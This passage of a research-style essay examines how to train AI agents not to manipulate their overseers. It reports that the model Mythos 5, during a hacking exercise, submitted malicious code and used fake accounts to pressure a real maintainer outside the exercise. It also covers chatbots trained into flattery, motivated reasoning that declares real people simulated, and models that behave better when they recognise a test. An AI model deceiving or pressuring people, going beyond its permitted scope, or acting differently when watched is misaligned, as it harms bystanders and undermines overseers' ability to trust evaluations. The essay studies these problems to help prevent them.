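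Other results in the same study give reason for caution. Without any training against deception, the instruction-tuned version of a larger Llama model misled patients less than its base model did when giving nutrition advice (0.33 versus 0.52), but misled buyers much more when selling houses (0.67 versus 0.20). Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the base model may have been too weak to use the strategies that the house task rewarded. When told to be truthful, the larger model still scored 0.75 on that task.

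### A penalty compared with an absence of reward

In the drafting example, a developer could apply a similar penalty with a responsive simulated overseer. Suppose the developer deducts λ times any rise in the probability of approval that the persuasive passage causes. The passage raises approval by 0.30 and costs 0.05 in time and length, so including it changes the agent's reward by

0.30 − 0.05 − 0.30λ.

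If λ is 1, the penalty cancels the gain and the change is −0.05, the same as with an unresponsive overseer. If λ is larger, persuasion is worse than an equally long but irrelevant paragraph.

| Training overseer | Effect of a persuasive passage on reward | Effect of an irrelevant paragraph | Rate of persuasion after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | −0.05 | −0.05 | 13% |
| Responsive, λ = 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 13% |
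| Responsive, λ = 2 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.8% |

Only the training in the last row singles out manipulation, so only that training could teach an aversion to it. Changing λ would make no difference with an unresponsive overseer, because that overseer's approval never rises, so the penalty never applies.

This simple penalty would also punish a sound argument that changed the overseer's mind. Measuring belief misalignment avoids this problem when the truth is known, as it is for five features of a house, but an overseer's standards have no known right answer. A developer could check whether a draft gave the overseer a false idea of the budget, but would find it much harder to say how cautious the overseer should be about risk. So such penalties are most useful against false or misleading claims, and least useful against appeals that change what the overseer is willing to accept.

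The agent might also learn to avoid only what the measure detects, as the booking chatbot did when it stopped lying and started discouraging users. Training with an unresponsive overseer is less prone to this problem because nobody has to recognise each form of manipulation. A developer could combine the two approaches, using unresponsive overseers for most tasks and adding responsive ones with a penalty for misleading claims.

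### Can later training wear restraint away?

Developers often train a model for other skills after teaching it to behave well. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether the good behaviour lasts, using 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in which even an ordinary request could lead to harm. After the model was trained for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gains remained. The researchers had expected to lose most of them, as had happened in studies of chat.

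*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite for web search. As models learned to search for accurate answers, they gradually lost their restraint about harmful searches from instruction tuning. The researchers penalised any query that moved the network's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful searches. This restored the earlier level of safety within 200 training steps and preserved the models' ability to answer ordinary questions.

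Restraint can last through training that doesn't reward it, but a developer can't assume it will. After instilling an aversion to manipulation and then training on an unresponsive overseer, the developer would have to measure the aversion again with people who respond.

Earlier safety training can also protect a policy by making bad behaviour too rare to reinforce, since reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this a safety buffer. In one test environment, two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned a lot of harmful exploitation, while chat models of the same size showed little or none. The direction of the effect could differ in other environments, depending on their design.

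Safety training did not stop the chatbots in the experiment by Williams and colleagues from learning to manipulate. One reason may be that slightly too agreeable replies are common enough for training to reinforce, and each round of training can start from the more agreeable replies of the round before. A drafting agent could move from courtesy to flattery in the same way if a developer later trained it on approvals from real overseers.

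*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides the clearest evidence here that good conduct can generalise. In its training tasks, the agent could complete the task within limits such as its permissions, but a shortcut that broke those limits earned more reward. Violations could become frequent even when only a minority of training tasks contained this conflict. But learned safety behaviour carried over to new tasks, new scenarios and different wording. It also adapted when the agent received wider permissions, which would not have happened if the agent had simply learned to avoid certain actions.

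The violations also carried over to new tasks, so transfer isn't limited to good conduct, and much depends on which behaviour the training teaches when a shortcut is available. The transfer of restraint in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* is therefore better evidence for training with responsive overseers and a penalty than for training with unresponsive overseers, who never offer the shortcut.

### An agent that put pressure on a real reviewer

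In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the tests ran without the cyber safeguards the company applies to its general release models. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

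UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer had no connection with the exercise. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The maintainer was in much the same position as the drafting agent's overseer, because the agent needed a person's approval and tried to get it by deception. The incident shows that a capable model can manipulate a reviewer during a long task when nobody has asked it to target that person. It doesn't show that the training remedy fails, because Mythos 5 had not trained on an unresponsive overseer, as far as anyone has reported, and a hacking exercise invites some deception.

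Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

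After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

An explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks far more than the facts about the maintainer did, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This result suggests that merely telling a deployed drafting agent that its overseers are real people may do little to protect them. If the agent was trained on unresponsive overseers, telling it this could even make manipulation more likely, because it implies that persuasion might now work. An instruction that forbids flattery and pressure would be a better precaution, but the agent might still find a tactic that the instruction did not mention.

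Like Mythos 5, other models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training. *ClawSafety* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents. If so, asking the drafting agent whether it would manipulate an overseer is a poor substitute for watching it work on a project that is about to fail.

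Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for continuing. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every instance they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that it favours whatever conclusion lets the model continue.

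Williams and colleagues saw something similar. When they let their trained chatbots write private reasoning, it was greatly distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. In the drafting case, an agent might write that praise for the overseer's team is useful context. A monitor looking for plans to manipulate could read that note and find nothing wrong.

### Why models stopped

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each one, the agent could attack someone outside the exercise.

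| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
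| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored the same, but their reasoning suggests different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Removing the obstacles could reveal this difference between the models. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, since many runs contained a mixture of reasons and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

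A policy newly trained on an unresponsive overseer resembles GPT-5.5 in that it faced a practical obstacle. Persuasion never worked on the overseer during training, and deployment removes that obstacle.

### Recognising tests and simulated people

A model may behave differently when it recognises that a setting is artificial. A test can overstate the danger if the model thinks the people are simulated and does things it would not do to real people, or understate it if the model thinks someone is checking its conduct and behaves better than usual.

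In the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. Astra's attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked much less, but also suspected one much more often.

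Tests can understate manipulation if an agent recognises them. Suppose a drafting agent manipulates in 20% of its drafts, both with real overseers and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 10%. If a newer version recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though it still manipulates real overseers in 20% of drafts.

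The newer Claude models may really have improved. In an analysis of separate incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it suggests updated training environments are responsible. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested.

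Written reasoning can also understate how often a model suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a network's internal activity found unwritten suspicions of this kind in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

These findings give developers less reason to trust restraint they have seen only in training, because current models may well notice that an unresponsive overseer is artificial.

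A policy that mistakes a real overseer for a simulated one could stay restrained or become manipulative, depending on why it refrains from manipulation. If it refrains because it expects persuasion to fail, it will probably stay restrained. If it refrains because it objects to manipulating people, the mistake could remove the objection, since the policy would believe that no real person was being wronged. Mythos 5's claim that the maintainer was simulated seems to have removed its objection in this way. A developer who wants an aversion to last should therefore penalise manipulation of simulated people even when the policy has correctly identified them as simulated.

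Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a recognisable test deserves less weight. To find out whether the drafting agent's restraint had lasted, a developer would need to observe its work with real reviewers, under its usual prompts and deadlines, and have other people check whether its messages had misled or pressured anyone.
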